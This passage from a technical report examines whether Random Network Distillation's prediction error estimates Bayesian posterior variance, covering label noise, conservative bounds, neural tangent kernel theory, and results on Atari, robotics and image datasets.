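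Not all later work meets that condition. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, make the predictor slightly larger than the target, which meets it. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty-aware Multi-modal Learning via Cross-modal Random Network Prediction*, make the predictor smaller, with two hidden layers to the target's three, to rule out trivial solutions. Part of their error may therefore come from the predictor's limited capacity, and that part would remain however much data they used.

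In every version, the bonus depends on how the predictor learns. When Burda and colleagues went from 32 parallel copies of the game to 128, they trained the predictor on only a quarter of the experience so that it would not learn faster and make the bonus fade sooner. The bonus then reflects a quarter of what the agent has seen, whereas a posterior variance would reflect all of it.

Mahankali, Hong and Agrawal, in *Does Novelty-Based Exploration Maximize Novelty?*, found a more serious effect in a small grid world where the agent trained on the RND bonus alone. The bonus in one corner rose from 0 at episode 10 to almost 0.2 by episode 20, the highest value on the grid. More data can never raise a Gaussian process's posterior variance at any point if the kernel and noise level are fixed. The error for a single random target can rise by chance, but a large rise is unlikely when the error is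 averaged over many outputs. A more likely cause is that training on recent observations changed the predictor's output elsewhere. Larger predictors did not prevent such rises.

### From a random prior to distillation

The Bayesian argument starts from the additive objective for one ensemble member, with $\theta^*$ for the weights drawn from the prior:

$$\theta = \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \lVert f_\theta(x_i) + f_{\theta^*}(x_i) - y_i \rVert^2 + \mathcal{R}(\theta),$$

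where $\mathcal{R}$ is the penalty. The member's prediction is $g = f_\theta + f_{\theta^*}$. In the linear Gaussian model with noisy labels, Lemma 3 makes $g$ an exact posterior sample. For networks, Burda and colleagues rely on the view of Osband and colleagues that an ensemble of such members approximates the posterior.

If every label $y_i$ is zero, the trainable part $f_\theta$ has to cancel the prior function at the training inputs, which means learning $-f_{\theta^*}$. This is the same task as learning $f_{\theta^*}$, because flipping the sign of the weights in a linear last layer flips the sign of the network's output. Fitting zero labels is therefore the same as distilling a random draw from the prior, with $f_{\theta^*}$ as the target and $-f_\theta$ as the predictor. The member's prediction $g$ is the target minus the predictor, so its square is the distillation error for that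 output.

A target with $k$ outputs supplies $k$ prior functions, and Burda and colleagues treat each output as one member of an ensemble. If the members' predictions average to zero, the mean of their squares is their variance. The distillation error is then an estimate of the ensemble's variance, or, in their words, "a quantification of uncertainty in predicting the constant zero function".

### Why zero labels do no harm in a linear model

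In the linear Gaussian model, the uncertainty about the zero function equals the uncertainty about the real task, because the posterior variance does not depend on the labels. Each posterior sample is linear in the labels, so replacing the real labels with zeros shifts all the samples at an input $x$ by the same amount, $k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$, and leaves their spread unchanged. With a zero-mean prior, the shifted samples are centred on zero, so their mean square is the variance.

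This no longer holds in a network that learns features. The real labels influence which features it learns, and those features determine which inputs it treats as similar. An RND predictor instead learns features that help it copy a random function. Osband and colleagues had made a related objection to bonuses based on estimated counts, where the similarity between inputs also doesn't depend on the task. In their linear example, such a bonus was unrelated to the uncertainty about the reward. RND with the right linear features would do better there, because its error depends on which combinations of weights the data determine. But when a network learns the features, nothing ensures that they suit the task.

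The RND error concerns a single observation, but an agent also needs to know how uncertain the total future reward is. Burda and colleagues therefore train a separate value estimate on the bonuses, so that a familiar state still has a high value if it leads to unfamiliar ones. *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration* (2026) treats RND as a simple case of its own method, which also learns a value function from the sum of a frozen prior and a trained correction, but uses a distribution of priors instead of one. In *Value Bonuses using Ensemble Errors for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each frozen target function is the value function for some random reward, so the error at one state includes the expected error at the next.

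### Shared weights and the assumption of no bias

The $k$ outputs of an RND network share every layer except the last, so the ensemble members are not independent. Dependence alone does not bias the average of their squared errors, but it can make the average less reliable. Wang and colleagues use 256 outputs. If these were independent and Gaussian, the standard error of the average would be about 9% of the variance. But if a particular draw of the shared layers made all the squared errors at some input 30% too large, adding outputs would not correct the average. Zanger and colleagues prove that the dependence disappears in the limit of infinite width.

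The assumption that the members average to zero holds if the initial weights are symmetric around zero. Flipping the sign of one output's last-layer weights in both networks gives a pair that was just as likely as the original, and training gives it the same error with the opposite sign, so the expected error is zero. On a real task, however, all members of an ensemble may miss the same sharp peak in the data, and neither their disagreement nor the distillation error would reveal this shared mistake.

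### The penalty and the predictor's starting point

Burda and colleagues leave out the penalty $\mathcal{R}$ once they set the labels to zero, and their listed experimental settings include no weight decay. In the one-weight model of the previous section, a predictor without a penalty matches the target exactly after one observation, so the error is 0 while the posterior variance is 0.5. Dropping the penalty amounts to assuming that the labels contain no noise. Wang and colleagues keep a penalty on the squared weights.

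The penalty also removes the effect of the predictor's starting point. A linear model trained with a penalty always converges to the same solution, which outputs zero wherever the data carry no information. The error there comes only from the target's output, which has the prior variance. Without the penalty, the predictor keeps its random initial output there, which doubles the expected error, as in the earlier straight-line case at $x = -1$.

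This factor of two is easy to correct when both networks start from the same distribution. In a linear model with noise-free labels and independent priors of equal variance on the weights, half the expected error of RND without a penalty equals the posterior variance at every input.

### The missing label noise

No constant factor corrects for the missing label noise. Lemma 3 adds a random draw to every label, and those draws should remain when the labels are set to zero, so that each member fits noise around zero. Burda and colleagues write their objective without the draws. Wang and colleagues repeat the argument as "theoretical support" for their uncertainty measure. They start from perturbed labels and then replace them with zeros, which also removes the noise. They also say the result estimates total uncertainty, including the aleatoric part, although a deterministic target contains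 no information about the noise in the task's labels.

The one-weight model, with prior and noise variances of 1 as before but $n$ observations in place of nine, shows how much is lost. The target is the prior draw $\tilde w$. With the penalty that the lemma prescribes, the predictor's weight $u$ minimises

$$n (u - \tilde w)^2 + u^2, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u = \frac{n}{n+1}\, \tilde w .$$

The difference between target and predictor is $\tilde w/(n+1)$, and since $\tilde w$ has variance 1, the expected squared error is

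$$\frac{1}{(n+1)^2}, \qquad \text{while the posterior variance is} \qquad \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

As in an anchored ensemble, only the prior draw's contribution remains. This contribution is 0.01 at $n = 9$, where the posterior variance is 0.1, and a hundredth of the posterior variance at $n = 99$.

Taking the square root of the expected error gives the right answer in this example, but it fails when a prediction depends on several directions in weight space. For example, for the straight line at $x = 0$, the posterior variance is 0.6 but the square root of the expected error is 0.72.

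The missing noise can change which of two inputs looks more uncertain. For example, two independent weights might each have prior variance 1, with one noisy observation of the first in the data and none of the second. A prediction equal to the first weight then has posterior variance 0.5, and a prediction equal to 0.6 times the second has 0.36. The expected distillation errors, with the penalty, are 0.25 and 0.36, so an agent or detector that relied on them would wrongly treat the second input as more uncertain.

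Adding the noise back fixes the example. For each observation, we toss a coin to set $c_i$ to $1$ or $-1$, and we train the predictor on the labels $\tilde w + c_i$. Its difference from the clean target is then $(c_1 + \dots + c_n - \tilde w)/(n+1)$, which has a variance of exactly $1/(n+1)$.

*Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the coin flips without a random target. After $n$ visits to a state, the best prediction is the average of $n$ flips, whose expected square is $1/n$. This is close to the posterior variance when $n$ is large, but it is undefined at $n = 0$ because there is no prior.

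| Observations | Posterior variance | RND with penalty | Coin flips alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | undefined |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 |

*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) also makes the labels random again, by sampling the target's output from a normal distribution. This need not bring back the noisy TV problem, because a bonus can use the predictor's distance from the mean of the labels, which shrinks as observations accumulate even though the distance from any single noisy label stays large.

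### Handwritten digits and *Montezuma's Revenge*

Burda and colleagues tested novelty detection most directly on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor on a mixture of zeros and one other digit, varying the proportions but not the total number of images. The zeros stood for situations an agent has met many times, and the other digit for rare ones. The error on new images of the rare digit fell as its number of training examples rose. This is evidence that the error ranks inputs sensibly, but it does not show whether the error has the right size. Burda and colleagues did not compare the error with a posterior.

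They also used the experiment to answer the objection that a powerful enough optimiser could find a predictor that copies the target on every input. Such a predictor exists, since it could have the target's own weights, and its error would be zero even on inputs unlike any in the training data. On MNIST, gradient descent did not find such a predictor. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (2026) traces cases where the error nevertheless collapses on novel inputs to targets that lack the kinds of variation on which the predictor would still make errors. But zero error on a new input is not always a fault. If the true function is known to be a straight line, two noise-free points determine it, and the posterior variance should then be zero everywhere.

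The main experiments were on six Atari games with rare rewards. Burda and colleagues added the bonus to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and ran most experiments for 1.97 billion frames. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the first level has 24 rooms, an agent that received only the bonus found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. With the game score included, the best agent often found 22. One longer run found all 24, completed the level once and reached 17,500 points.

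| Game | RND | PPO, no bonus | Bonus from predicting the next observation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| *Venture* | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| *Gravitar* | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| *Private Eye* | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| *Solaris* | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| *Pitfall!* | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND's 2018 score on *Montezuma's Revenge* was more than twice the previous best of 3,700 for methods without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. Such scores are weak evidence about uncertainty because they depend on the whole agent, and OpenAI reported that small implementation details decided whether the agent left the first room. A bonus with a deterministic target but no draw from a prior also beat PPO on *Montezuma's Revenge*, though it did less well than RND. It was based on the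 reconstruction error of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input.

Mahankali and colleagues tested how much of the improvement depends on measuring novelty. They replaced the RND bonus with rewards from an untrained network whose last layer they redrew at random from time to time, so the rewards contained no information about what the agent had seen. On thirteen Atari games where RND had clearly beaten PPO, the random rewards matched or outperformed RND on most of them, although RND remained better on *Montezuma's Revenge*. In their grid world, the trained agent often failed to seek out the bonus it was trained to maximise. At episode 30 it collected 0.19, while a policy of random moves would have collected 10.64. A better score than PPO therefore doesn't show that a bonus measures novelty, and it is much weaker evidence that the bonus measures a posterior variance.

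Once the agent had collected the rewards it could reach reliably, it often kept jumping over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that such dangerous moments continue to earn a bonus because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience. The agent also seldom completed the first level, which requires it to save two of the four keys for the last two doors and pass up easier doors that would give an immediate reward. Burda and colleagues conclude that RND can handle the consequences of short-term decisions but cannot plan over such long periods.

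### Uses in 2025 and 2026

In robotics, Römer and colleagues use RND to predict when a robot is about to fail. Both networks receive the control policy's internal representation of the robot's observations, and the predictor trains only on successful runs. The system sums the predictor's error over a short time window and compares the total with a threshold. Conformal prediction sets this threshold, using scores from a few further successful runs to keep the rate of false alarms below a chosen level. The system raises an alarm only if the policy's proposed actions are also unusually scattered, because a robot can often cope with an unfamiliar scene. The threshold compensates for any constant scaling of the prediction error, so the method only needs that error to be higher before failures than in normal operation.

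RND is also used in reinforcement learning for language models, where a model receives a reward when a program confirms its answer. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists it among many proposals for making such models try new lines of reasoning. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, train small predictors on a language model's hidden states and give correct solutions a larger reward when the distillation error is high. Adding this bonus directly to the reward made the solutions more varied but slightly lowered accuracy in mathematics and damaged the model's general knowledge. They therefore give the bonus to a separate copy of the model and train the main model on a filtered set of that copy's correct solutions. The main model then outperformed one trained by the standard method for four times as many steps. Other novelty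 bonuses also improved on the standard method, so the gain does not depend on a Bayesian interpretation of RND.

*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) uses a similar prediction error as a language model generates text, to steer it towards less predictable continuations. Its predictor learns to reproduce the outputs of the model's own deep layers rather than those of a random network. This target is not a draw from a prior, so the zero-label argument does not cover it.

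## 2020: A lower bound on the error for any predictor

The zero-label argument is exact only for models that are linear in their weights, and only if the predictor reaches the right solution. Ciosek, Fortuin and colleagues proved an inequality instead in *Conservative Uncertainty Estimation By Fitting Prior Networks* (ICLR 2020). If the target is drawn from a Gaussian process, the expected distillation error is at least the posterior variance under that process. They call an estimate with this property conservative. The inequality holds for any predictor architecture and training procedure, because a worse predictor only makes the error larger.

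### The estimator

Their method trains $B$ pairs of networks. For each pair $i$, it draws a target $f_i$ with random weights, records the target's outputs on the training inputs, and trains a predictor $h_i$ with those outputs as labels. A separate network learns the real task, so the method can add uncertainty estimates to a model that already exists. If each network has $M$ outputs, the error of pair $i$ at a new input $x$ is

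$$e_i(x) = \frac{1}{M} \lVert f_i(x) - h_i(x) \rVert^2 .$$

From the $B$ errors the method computes their mean and their standard deviation,

$$\bar e(x) = \frac{1}{B} \sum_i e_i(x), \qquad \hat v(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{B} \sum_i \big(e_i(x) - \bar e(x)\big)^2},$$

and combines them into

$$\hat\sigma^2(x) = \max\big(0,\; \bar e(x) + \beta\, \hat v(x) - \sigma_A^2\big).$$

The term $\beta \hat v$ accounts for uncertainty about the estimate itself. If two pairs have errors of 0.05 and 0.15 at the same input, the mean is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.05, so setting $\beta = 1$ raises the estimate to 0.15. The constant $\sigma_A^2$ is the variance of any noise in the target's outputs, and subtracting it leaves the epistemic uncertainty. With one pair and no noise, both adjustments are zero and the estimate is RND's distillation error.

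### Why the error cannot average less than the posterior variance

The proof takes one output and treats the predictor as someone trying to guess the target. Let $D$ be everything the predictor learns about the target, namely the training inputs and the target's (possibly noisy) outputs there. Let $\mu_D(x)$ and $s^2(x)$ be the posterior mean and variance of the target's value at $x$ given $D$. The error then splits into two parts:

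$$f(x) - h(x) = \big(f(x) - \mu_D(x)\big) + \big(\mu_D(x) - h(x)\big).$$

Once $D$ is known, the first part is random with mean zero and variance $s^2(x)$. The second part is fixed, apart from any randomness in the training of $h$, which is independent of the target. When the sum is squared, the cross term therefore averages to zero. Averaging over $D$ as well gives the identity behind the paper's Proposition 1:

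$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - h(x))^2\big] = s^2(x) + \mathbb{E}\big[(\mu_D(x) - h(x))^2\big] \;\geq\; s^2(x).$$

The posterior mean minimises the expected squared error, and that minimum is the posterior variance. Any other guess increases the expected error by its squared distance from the posterior mean. For a Gaussian process, $s^2(x)$ doesn't depend on the observed values, so the posterior variance on the right of the inequality is also the posterior variance for the real task, provided the prior, the noise and the inputs are the same. With $M$ outputs, the inequality holds for each one and hence for their average, whether or not the outputs are independent.

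The single-weight model with nine noisy observations illustrates the identity for predictors of very different quality, with prior and noise variances both set to 1.

| Predictor | Expected error | Posterior variance | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Average of the nine labels | 0.111 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| Always zero | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Untrained, with a random weight | 2 | 0.1 | 1.9 |

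Equality holds only if the predictor always outputs the posterior mean. A linear model trained with the correct penalty does this. A network generally doesn't, because its output still depends on its starting weights and gradient descent interpolates between the training points differently from the posterior mean. Even at infinite width, where Zanger and colleagues describe the trained predictor exactly, its kernel differs from the one that describes random networks before training.

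The previous section halved the distillation error to remove the effect of the predictor's random start. Proposition 1 doesn't cover the halved error. If the predictor already matched the posterior mean, halving its error would give half the posterior variance, so the correction is safe only where we know how far the error exceeds the posterior variance.

### What the predictor may know about the target

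The bound applies only to predictors that learn about the target solely from $D$. If the predictor and target networks started from the same weights, the error would be zero everywhere before training, and the inequality would fail.

The same condition applies to label noise. In the single-weight model, an RND predictor with clean labels had an expected error of only a tenth of the posterior variance after nine observations. This doesn't contradict the proposition, because clean labels give the predictor more information about its target than noisy labels would, and the posterior variance given clean labels is 0. The error is conservative relative to that posterior, but not relative to the posterior for a noisy task. A bound for a noisy task requires adding noise of the same variance to the predictor's labels.

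Standard RND has no such noise, so its error is a safe upper estimate only for tasks whose labels are close to deterministic. Image classes often are, as are the rewards in many games, but medical outcomes and sensor readings usually aren't.

### Could the predictor copy the target's weights?

Burda and colleagues had shown that a predictor trained by gradient descent on handwritten digits did not copy the target everywhere, in response to the objection that it could. The identity above is a better answer to that objection because it applies to every optimiser.

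Many functions agree with the target on the training inputs but differ from one another elsewhere. The target is one of them, but $D$ contains no information that distinguishes it from the others. An optimiser might find it by luck in one case, but its expected error over targets drawn from the prior cannot be below the posterior variance. So when the data leave the function undetermined, giving the predictor enough capacity to copy the target does not remove this average error.

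This answer works for a Gaussian process with a typical network kernel, which a finite number of observations can never fully determine. A real target has finitely many weights, and each training input supplies as many numbers as the target has outputs. For a target with 10,000 weights and 256 outputs, 40 inputs already supply 10,240 numbers. Without noise, that can be enough in principle to work out the function, in which case the posterior variance under the finite network's own prior is zero and the bound no longer guarantees a positive error. The error then stays above zero only because the weights are hard to recover by gradient descent in practice. Faster or better optimisers could reduce this error, although label noise would restore some of it.

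### Priors that are not Gaussian processes

For a general prior the posterior variance depends on the observed values, so $s^2(x)$ becomes $s_D^2(x)$ and the average over $D$ no longer leaves it unchanged. The weaker result is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x) - h(x))^2\big] \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_D\big[s_D^2(x)\big].$$

The right-hand side is the posterior variance averaged over data that the prior would generate. The real task has only one set of labels, and the posterior variance given those labels may be higher than this average.

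Suppose a function's values at different inputs are independent Gaussians with mean zero, given a shared standard deviation that is either 1 or 10 with equal probability. The best predictor for an unseen input always guesses zero, and its expected squared error is 50.5. If the only real label is 0, a standard deviation of 1 becomes ten times as likely as 10, and the posterior variance at an unseen input is 10. If the label is 30, the standard deviation is almost certainly 10, and the posterior variance is about 100. The expected distillation error of 50.5 is conservative for the first dataset but about half the posterior variance for the second.

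Finite networks have a mild form of this problem. With Gaussian weights in the last layer, the outputs are Gaussian for any fixed hidden-layer weights, but their covariance depends on those weights, which are random. This variation shrinks as the layers get wider, and in the infinite-width limit the prior is a Gaussian process.

If the predictor's output is a linear function of the target's outputs on the training set, its expected error depends only on the prior's covariances. The bound for the Gaussian process with the same covariances therefore holds even if the prior is not Gaussian. Only a predictor that uses the target's outputs nonlinearly, for example to work out the target's weights, can have an expected error below this bound.

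### One target instead of an average

Ciosek and colleagues write in their abstract that their estimates "never underestimate a posterior uncertainty". The proposition gives this only in expectation over random targets, and a user usually has one target. The difference between the predictor and that target can be zero even at an input very different from the training data.

How often the squared error falls far below the posterior variance depends on the number of outputs. In the best case, the predictor equals the posterior mean, and each output's error is Gaussian with variance equal to the posterior variance. With one output, the squared error is then below a tenth of the posterior variance about 25% of the time. With ten independent outputs, the average squared error is that low about 0.02% of the time. But this average is still below the posterior variance in 56% of draws, so even though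 the estimate has exactly the right expectation here, it is too low more often than too high.

A margin turns the result into one for a single draw. If the estimate $\bar e(x)$ has variance at most $v$, Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity strays far from its mean, gives

$$\bar e(x) + \sqrt{\frac{v}{\delta}} \;\geq\; s^2(x) \quad \text{with probability at least } 1 - \delta .$$

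The margin needs the square root of the variance, because the inequality is false in general with $v/\sqrt{\delta}$. Suppose the posterior variance is 0.1 and a predictor with one output outputs the posterior mean, so that $v = 0.02$. For $\delta = 0.05$, the correct margin is 0.63. Without the square root, it is 0.09, and the sum is then less than the posterior variance about 25% of the time instead of at most 5%.

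The correct margin is large when there are few outputs. With ten independent outputs and $\delta = 0.05$, it is twice the posterior variance, so the guaranteed estimate is on average three times the posterior variance. With a thousand independent outputs, the margin falls to a fifth of the posterior variance. In a finite network, however, the outputs share layers and so are not independent, and only using more pairs reduces the variation that comes from those layers.

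The estimator's term $\beta \hat v$ serves as this margin, but uses the observed standard deviation instead of a proven bound. $\hat v$ measures the spread of single pairs, and the mean of $B$ independent pairs varies less by a factor of $\sqrt B$. Choosing $\beta = 1$ with ten pairs therefore corresponds to $\delta = 0.1$, if $\hat v$ is accurate. With one pair, $\hat v$ is zero, so there is no margin. The usual form of RND uses one pair, which takes the least compute, so its guarantee holds only on average.

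### What happens with more data

An untrained predictor satisfies Proposition 1 at every input, so conservatism alone doesn't make an estimate useful. The estimate also has to shrink where data accumulate. Ciosek and colleagues prove that it goes to zero as the numbers of training inputs and pairs grow, a property they call concentration.

The result treats distillation as ordinary supervised learning with the target's outputs as labels. It assumes that training can reduce the training error to no more than the noise, however large the training set. It also assumes that the predictor's outputs are bounded and that the predictor is Lipschitz, meaning its output changes by at most some constant $L$ per unit of distance between inputs. Because such a predictor cannot change abruptly, one that fits many samples must also do well on new samples from the same distribution.

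The noise-free case shows why the Lipschitz condition helps. If predictor and target agree at a training input, and neither can change faster than $L$, then they differ by at most $2Ld$ at a distance $d$ from that input. With $L = 1$ and a training input 0.1 away, the squared error is at most 0.04. As the training inputs fill the region, $d$ goes to zero and so does the error.

This guarantee is weak for real images. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 input dimensions, and no dataset fills a space that large. Real images occupy a small part of the space, which helps, but the theorem gives no usable rate for a particular dataset. It also doesn't establish how fast the error falls relative to the posterior variance. The error could stay many times too large at any dataset size anyone could collect and still converge to zero.

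The assumption about training also needs checking in practice. If the predictor is too small or training stops early, more data won't remove all of its error on familiar inputs. Proposition 1 still holds, because the leftover error counts towards the gap, but concentration fails.

### What a conservative estimate can still get wrong

Conservatism is defined by comparing the estimate with a posterior variance, which may be only weakly related to how wrong the model is. Ciosek and colleagues discuss a prior that contains only straight lines. Under this prior, the error is correctly zero everywhere after two noise-free points.

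But suppose the real labels come from the curve $y = x^2$ and the two training inputs are 0 and 1. The model fits the line $y = x$ and predicts 10 at $x = 10$, where the true value is 100. The distillation error there is 0, and it can't reveal the mistake because the predictor is trained only on the outputs of a straight line. This doesn't violate the bound, since the exact posterior also has no uncertainty at that point. With a third label, anyone who looked at the fit would see the problem, but the distillation error would still be 0.

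Network priors can fail in the same way, though less severely, because they are far more flexible than straight lines. If real functions vary in ways that random networks of the chosen design rarely do, the posterior variance is too small, and an estimate slightly above it may be too small as well.

The expected error can exceed the posterior variance by any amount. The untrained predictor in the table above has an expected error of 2 where the posterior variance is 0.1, so intervals based on it would be about 4.5 times too wide. Overestimates may be safe for an alarm that stops a robot, but they make an exploring agent waste time on states it already knows, and a doctor who receives a warning on every scan soon learns to ignore the warnings.

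An upper bound can also rank two inputs in the wrong order, because it may exceed the posterior variance by more for one than for the other. The previous section's example had two independent weights, with one noisy observation of the first and none of the second. The first weight has a posterior variance of 0.5, and 0.8 times the second has 0.64. A predictor that has learned nothing and outputs zero has expected errors of 1 and 0.64. Both errors are at least as large as the posterior variances, but the more familiar quantity gets the higher score. This could happen with real images if some familiar ones are harder for the predictor to fit.

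*Epistemic Uncertainty and Observation Noise with the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Calvo-Ordoñez, Palla and Ciosek, 2024), which shares an author with the 2020 paper, contains a bound without this weakness in scale. It describes the 2020 result as an upper bound on a posterior whose kernel is the initialisation kernel, the covariance between a random network's outputs at two inputs before training. Its own method estimates the posterior variance for another kernel, which governs how very wide networks train. The method trains some predictors on fixed patterns of labels given by the eigenvectors of the kernel matrix and others on random noise, and uses both to work out how much to subtract from the prior variance.

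Leaving out the predictors trained on noise saves computation, but it also drops one of the terms to be subtracted, $\sigma^2 M M^\top$ with $M = k_*^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1}$. This term is the label noise's contribution to the posterior variance. It can't exceed the posterior variance, so the result without the subtraction is an upper bound that is at most twice the true value. In the single-weight model with nine observations, the bound is 0.19 and the true value is 0.1. The factor-of-two limit requires one predictor for every eigenvector, and using fewer loosens the bound. Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues tested the method only on a toy regression problem with one input dimension, where five predictors came close to the exact posterior.

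### Detection tests on small images

Ciosek and colleagues tested their method on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes. They trained on four of the classes and used AUROC to measure how well the uncertainty scores separated those classes from held-out ones and from SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. They ran the test with one model and with ten, and compared the scores with those of deep ensembles and dropout. They report that the random priors outperformed deep ensembles.

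The comparison with a single model is slightly unfair to that model. An ensemble of one has no members to disagree, so its score can only come from its predicted class probabilities. These are also uncertain when a familiar image is ambiguous, which lowers the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar classes. The distillation error doesn't depend on class labels, so it avoids this problem. The result is good evidence that one target and one predictor can detect unfamiliar images with little compute, but it provides little evidence about whether their error is close to a posterior variance.

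With the full training set, the predictors did not reach an error near zero even on images they had trained on. Ciosek and colleagues therefore repeated the test with only 75 training images, which the predictor could fit almost perfectly, so the scores on those images fell close to zero, as the theory requires. A flexible enough network can fit 75 images under almost any theory of uncertainty, however. The full dataset is closer to how people use the method, and there the training assumption behind concentration did not hold. (A further test varied the scale of the target's initial weights, which is part of the choice of prior.)

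They also plotted what they call calibration curves, which show the classifier's average accuracy on images whose estimated uncertainty is below a given threshold. If accuracy rises as the threshold falls, the estimates help in deciding when to trust the classifier. But like the AUROC, the curves test only how the estimates rank the images. They would look equally good if every estimate were a hundred times too large, which the bound allows.

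CIFAR-10 is also a poor dataset for comparing methods on this kind of ranking. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) found that most of the estimators it tested came within 0.02 of a plain classifier's AUROC at predicting which answers were correct, and that the best reached 0.95. It also measured accuracy on the remaining images when the classifier skipped those it was most uncertain about, averaged over the fraction skipped. All methods but one scored above 0.99, mainly because classifiers make so few mistakes on this dataset. A classifier that is right 95% of the time would score about 0.95 even if it skipped images at random.

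Testing the size of an estimate requires a different kind of experiment. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) reports one on CIFAR-10 that included the epinet, a small attachment to a classifier in which a trainable part learns to cancel a frozen random part, much like an ensemble member with a prior function. The test collects 50 predictions per image under different random inputs, treats them as a predicted distribution over class probabilities, and checks that distribution for calibration. A simple method that calibrates its predictions on images with several independent labels each achieved strong results on this measure. The 2020 paper reported no similar test alongside its bound.

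Later detection tests have been less favourable to distillation. In *Uncertainty Surrogates for Deep Learning*, Achanta and Tagasovska (2021) used RND as one of several baselines for a method that trains a classifier's second-to-last layer to reproduce a fixed picture for each class. They split each of four image datasets at random into five known and five held-out classes, and their method scored higher than RND and the other baselines on all four. The task was similar to the one in the 2020 experiment, but this was not a replication, because the network, the splits and the competing methods were different. Achanta and Tagasovska were also testing their own method.

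## 2020: Why an ensemble of wide networks is not yet a Bayesian posterior

The 2020 lower bound does not show how far the distillation error lies above the posterior variance. Finding that out requires an exact description of what a trained network outputs away from its training data. Nobody has one for ordinary networks, but one has been available since 2018 for networks with infinitely wide layers. It gives the variance of a deep ensemble in closed form, and that variance is generally not a posterior variance.

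### Infinitely wide networks before training

A network with one hidden layer is enough to show what happens as the width grows. Let it have $n$ hidden units and the output

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j\, \varphi(u_j^\top x),$$

where $u_j$ holds the weights into unit $j$, $v_j$ is its output weight and $\varphi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. All the weights start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and the factor $1/\sqrt n$ stops the output from growing with the width.

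The output is a sum of $n$ independent random terms. By the central limit theorem, its values at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as $n$ grows, so an infinitely wide random network is a draw from a Gaussian process. The process has mean zero, and its kernel is the initialisation kernel

$$\kappa(x, x') = \mathbb{E}_u\big[\varphi(u^\top x)\, \varphi(u^\top x')\big].$$

Radford Neal derived this for one hidden layer in the 1990s. For deeper networks the same argument works layer by layer.

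### Infinitely wide networks after training

Now train the network on inputs $X$ with labels $y$ by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps, on half the sum of squared errors. Each weight moves in the direction that reduces the loss, and together these movements change the output at an input $x$ at the rate

$$\frac{d f_t(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i \Theta(x, x_i)\,\big(f_t(x_i) - y_i\big), \qquad \Theta(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(x)^\top \nabla_\theta f(x').$$

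The function $\Theta$ is the neural tangent kernel. An error at $x_i$ strongly changes the output at $x$ if the two outputs depend on the weights in similar ways. In an ordinary network, $\Theta$ depends on the random starting weights and changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved in 2018 that both effects disappear in the infinite-width limit. In the network above, each weight moves by an amount of order $1/\sqrt n$. That is too little to change any hidden unit noticeably, but the $n$ small changes add up to a finite change in the output.

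With a constant kernel the equation is linear and has an exact solution. Once training has converged,

$$f_\infty(x) = f_0(x) + a(x)^\top \big(y - f_0(X)\big), \qquad a(x)^\top = \Theta(x, X)\, \Theta(X, X)^{-1}.$$

This is kernel regression with the tangent kernel. The trained network equals its random starting function $f_0$ plus a weighted sum of $f_0$'s errors on the training set. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) proves that a network of width $n$ stays within order $1/\sqrt n$ of this solution if the learning rate is below a threshold.

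For the network with one hidden layer, the tangent kernel is

$$\Theta(x, x') = \kappa(x, x') + x^\top x'\; \mathbb{E}_u\big[\varphi'(u^\top x)\, \varphi'(u^\top x')\big].$$

The first term comes from the output weights and the second from the hidden weights. At any depth, the kernel that governs training is the sum of the initialisation kernel, which comes from the last layer, and a contribution from the earlier layers.

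### Which weights the posterior is about

Because the weights of a very wide network hardly move, a first-order expansion around the starting weights $\theta_0$ describes the network throughout training:

$$f(x; \theta) \approx f(x; \theta_0) + J(x)\,(\theta - \theta_0),$$

where $J(x)$ is the row vector of gradients $\nabla_\theta f(x; \theta_0)$. The right-hand side is the linearised network. It is still nonlinear in the input but linear in the weights, like the linear model at the start of this report, with the gradients as its fixed features.

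The function $J(x)\,w$ has one entry of $w$ for each weight in the network. If $w$ has a Gaussian prior with mean zero and identity covariance, the prior covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ is $J(x) J(x')^\top$, which is the tangent kernel. A Gaussian process with this kernel is therefore a Bayesian linear model over all the weights of the linearised network, and its posterior variance measures uncertainty about those weights.

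In the original network, the weights enter the function nonlinearly, so the same Gaussian distribution over them gives the initialisation kernel $\kappa$ instead. Exact Bayesian inference in an infinitely wide network with that prior gives the posterior under $\kappa$. Zanger and colleagues call the tangent-kernel posterior the exact posterior of an infinitely wide network, which is correct for the linearised network. "Uncertainty about the weights" therefore has two meanings here, which can lead to very different variances.

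### The variance of a trained ensemble

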